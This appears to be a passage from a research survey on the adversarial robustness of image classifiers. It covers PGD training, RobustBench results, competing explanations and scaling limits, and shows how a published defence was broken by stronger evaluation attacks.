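Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. In the version that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used on CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

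1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random perturbation of at most 8/255 to each.
2. Hold the weights still and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each image.
3. Move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, then trim any total change larger than 8/255. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
4. Hold the perturbed images still and adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss.

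The attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training against a single gradient step takes less, but it left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks with no robustness to PGD at 8/255. Network size also matters. Some small networks that could learn to classify clean images gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

### How robust are the best networks?

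The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, from Bartoldson and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same list. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, and 83.9% clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026) found no RobustBench entry newer than 2024 in *VanillaBench*, so RobustBench may be missing better networks.

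Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Where figures existed, Bunzel compared the RobustBench networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. But since 2017 the best CIFAR-10 networks have gained about 30 points of robust accuracy and 6 points of clean accuracy, so an unavoidable conflict between robust and clean accuracy cannot explain the part of the loss that has disappeared.

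### What each account prescribes

If near-linear behaviour caused adversarial examples, making networks less linear should help. One defence on RobustBench keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, which makes the network's response jump as the input changes. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a stronger attack. Training networks to be more linear around each image worked much better, reaching 52.84%, close to the 53.08% of a leading form of adversarial training from that year. A penalty on curvature, which also pushes networks towards linearity, reached 38.5%. Smoothing does not reliably help, though, since a method that regularizes the network's gradients scored 0.26%.

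Under the geometric explanations, the only remedies where the theorems apply are to change the data or settle for robustness to smaller perturbations. The rise in accuracy from 44% to 74% shows that most of the early networks' errors were not an unavoidable result of geometry.

More training data has greatly improved robustness. One method on RobustBench reached 57.09% robust accuracy when it used only the CIFAR-10 photographs and 67.73% with 20 million generated images added, even though the second network was slightly smaller. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.3% to 92.2%. These gains support the limited-data account, but the image generator learned from the same CIFAR-10 photographs, so the added images contain no new observations of the world. The original photographs apparently held enough information to train a more robust network, but adversarial training on them alone failed to extract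 it.

The account based on non-robust features implies that they should be suppressed. Adversarial training does this indirectly, by penalizing a network for relying on anything that an attacker can reverse. MeanSparse is a more direct attempt. It removes small variations in the internal features of a network that is already adversarially trained, on the theory that these variations matter more to the attacker than to the classification. The table compares each modified network with the one it was built on. In the last row, the modification is instead an added layer designed to settle into stable states.

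| Addition | Dataset | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second network | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable-state layer | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition appeared to make the network more robust under AutoAttack, but made it slightly less robust under stronger attacks. MeanSparse's ImageNet score of 62.12%, the highest in Bunzel's survey, may be too high for the same reason.

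Suppressing predictive patterns would also miss the adversarial examples that do not use them. Crawford and colleagues applied the random image changes the network had seen in training to examples of this kind, made with a budget of 16/255. The network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time. So the two kinds of example may need different defences.

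If gradient descent's bias causes adversarial examples, a different training rule or architecture should produce a robust network from clean images alone. Min and Vidal's modified activation function made networks more robust on handwritten digits, but the ten highest CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench all use adversarial training. Among networks trained that way, architecture has made only a small difference. With the same number of generated images, a redesigned network scored 71.07%, against 70.69% for the standard design.

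None of the work described here fairly tests the superposition account on image networks, since Stevinson and colleagues gave more room only to the last layer. The RobustBench entry closest to such a test pushes the hidden representations of different classes apart. It scored 0.28%, but separating ten classes does not necessarily reduce the overlap among the many underlying features.

If the latent-variable account is right, teaching a model the concept in more detail should make it more robust. Attempts to do this include generative classifiers, training on human similarity judgements, and finer labels. Wang and colleagues did not set out to test finer labels, but they adversarially trained the same network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on a larger version with about 19,000. With equal amounts of training, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 54.7% to 56.1%. That is a small gain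 for 19 times as many classes, and the extra images could account for all of it.

They also trained on web images with captions in place of labels, which raised the figure to 62.2%. That run used about three times as many training samples as their longest run with the same network on the 19,000 classes, which reached 58.3%. Using a larger model to process the captions changed almost nothing. None of these results isolates the effect of richer supervision, which would require keeping the images fixed and varying only how detailed the labels are.

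### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether adversarial training simply needs to be bigger. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. In the formula, less realistic generated images raise both B and E. E was 0.56 with one of the better generators and would be 0.48 with a perfect one.

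The formula implied that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters scored 71.59% using the same amount of computation as the previous best method, whose network had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%.

Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. Their largest run used a little over 10^21. Extrapolating across almost nine orders of magnitude makes the estimate somewhat doubtful, but even if it is a thousand times too high, training would take an impractical three years on the same processors.

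Wang and colleagues saw no such levelling off on ImageNet. Their largest network had about a billion parameters and trained on more than five billion samples from a web collection. To limit the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a one- or two-step attack, then finished on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a smaller test, a one-step attack in the first stage worked as well as a three-step one, so a weak attack can be enough if a stronger one follows. They also found that network size and data have to grow together. Roughly doubling the network's parameters raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points on ordinary ImageNet, but by 2.2 points with the larger labelled collection and longer training.

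The largest network also resisted attacks it had not trained on. Although it trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, it scored 70.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network. The latent-variable account predicts this sort of transfer, but the test is fairly mild, because an ℓ2 change of 2 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture moves each value by only about 1.3 steps out of 255, well inside the limit of 4 used in training. Only perturbations concentrated on part of the picture are new to the network.

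*Get RICH or Die Scaling* is a 2025 paper on another approach, which uses extra computation when the network answers instead of during training.

### Attacks that change the right answer

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that robust accuracy would stop at 90% because some attacked images no longer show what their labels say. They asked three members of the research team and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. The three people later classified the unaltered versions too.

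The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have been right about the 7,371 images the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest were too ambiguous to identify. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

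The study is small, and its participants knew what it was for. The images were also hard even before the attack, since they are only 32 pixels wide and the set includes every clean image that the network got wrong. The reported drop in accuracy implies that participants misclassified between 11% and 15% of the unaltered versions. Those errors account for three or four of the ten points participants lost, leaving about six for the attack, so the close match between the human score and the forecast is partly luck.

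Even six points matter, because they undermine an assumption behind the usual budget of 8/255. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are much further apart than this budget allows an attacker to move them, but they measured distances between photographs in the dataset. An attacker only needs to reach some image that people would call a deer, which can be much closer than any existing photograph of one.

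### Ignoring changes that matter

The adversarial training objective assigns the original label y to every image within the perturbation budget, including any that now show something else. A network that fits this objective perfectly will misclassify those images.

Suppose an input is a single number, and the correct answer is A above zero and B below it. The data contains equal numbers of As, all at 0.1, and Bs, all at −2. A classifier that learned the true rule would put its boundary at 0. With a perturbation budget of 1, an attacker can move each A from 0.1 to −0.9. The classifier then answers B, which is correct, but the benchmark still labels the input A, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 50%. A classifier with its boundary at −0.95 has a robust accuracy of 100%, even though it is wrong about every input between −0.95 and 0.

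The wrong rule scores higher because the benchmark favors the widest margin around the data, and the true boundary isn't in the middle of the gap. Reducing the perturbation budget below 0.1 doesn't solve the problem, because both classifiers then score 100% and the test no longer distinguishes them. Norm robustness only requires the answer to stay the same within a fixed distance, so a classifier can achieve it without learning the intended concept, which requires the answer to change exactly when the class does.

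Researchers call the fault in the second classifier excessive invariance, and ordinary networks have it too. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet photograph without changing a network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Once a network uses enough evidence to predict the label, this loss does little to make it use the rest.

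Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that adversarial training to resist norm-bounded perturbations left networks more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter an input's true class but not the network's answer.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that even networks with certified robustness can be made to fail. The researchers made small changes to images, within the certified budget, that led people to give them a different label. The network's answer stayed the same, as the certificate guaranteed, so it was now wrong. Tramèr and colleagues trace the fault to features in standard datasets that are too robust. These features predict the label but survive larger changes than the label itself does, as with the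 boundary at −0.95.

This makes robust accuracy harder to use as evidence about concepts. A low score shows that a network is sensitive to changes that people ignore, as long as the attacked images are still valid. A high score at a large perturbation budget could mean that the network has the right concept or that it also ignores changes that matter to people. To tell which, researchers need images on both sides of the human boundary, labeled by people who have seen the altered versions.

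### A defence before and after a stronger attack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) based the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* on a version of the latent-variable account. They suggest that adversarial examples exist because networks classify images in a subtly different way from people, and they tried to narrow the difference without adversarial training. Their network receives each image at four resolutions at once, with random noise, shifts and colour changes, to imitate how a moving eye samples a scene.

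It also makes a prediction at several layers, because earlier layers often still classify an object correctly when an attack makes the last layer misclassify it. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then ranks the classes by, for example, their third-highest score across the layers. An attacker therefore has to cause errors in several layers at once.

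Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. When they optimized an image to raise the score for a class, the result looked like that class to a person. They proposed that any network whose attacks look meaningful to people will also be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The network behind the 72% figure was not public, so they trained their own with the released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset at 8/255. In the table, each of the three attacks listed below 500-step PGD adds something to the one above it.

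| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD against a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and averaging, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

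Most of the apparent robustness came from gradients that pointed the attacker in unhelpful directions. The random changes made the gradients noisy, and CrossMax made them worse. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that simpler network and used the resulting images on the full defence. None of these techniques was new. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide, had already advised averaging over a defence's randomness and checking that attacks succeed when the randomness is switched off.

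An existing diagnostic would also have shown that the evaluation was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every test image definitely had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence that no adversarial examples existed.

The result is evidence that a network can lack robustness even when attacks on it look meaningful. It doesn't refute the explanation that inspired the defence, because the network may still classify very differently from people. But researchers can't conclude that a network has acquired human concepts just because the perturbations that fool it are recognisable.

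Attacks need checking as well. Fort found that a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation had let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size, which made the defence look even weaker than it was. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and testing them with a separate program.
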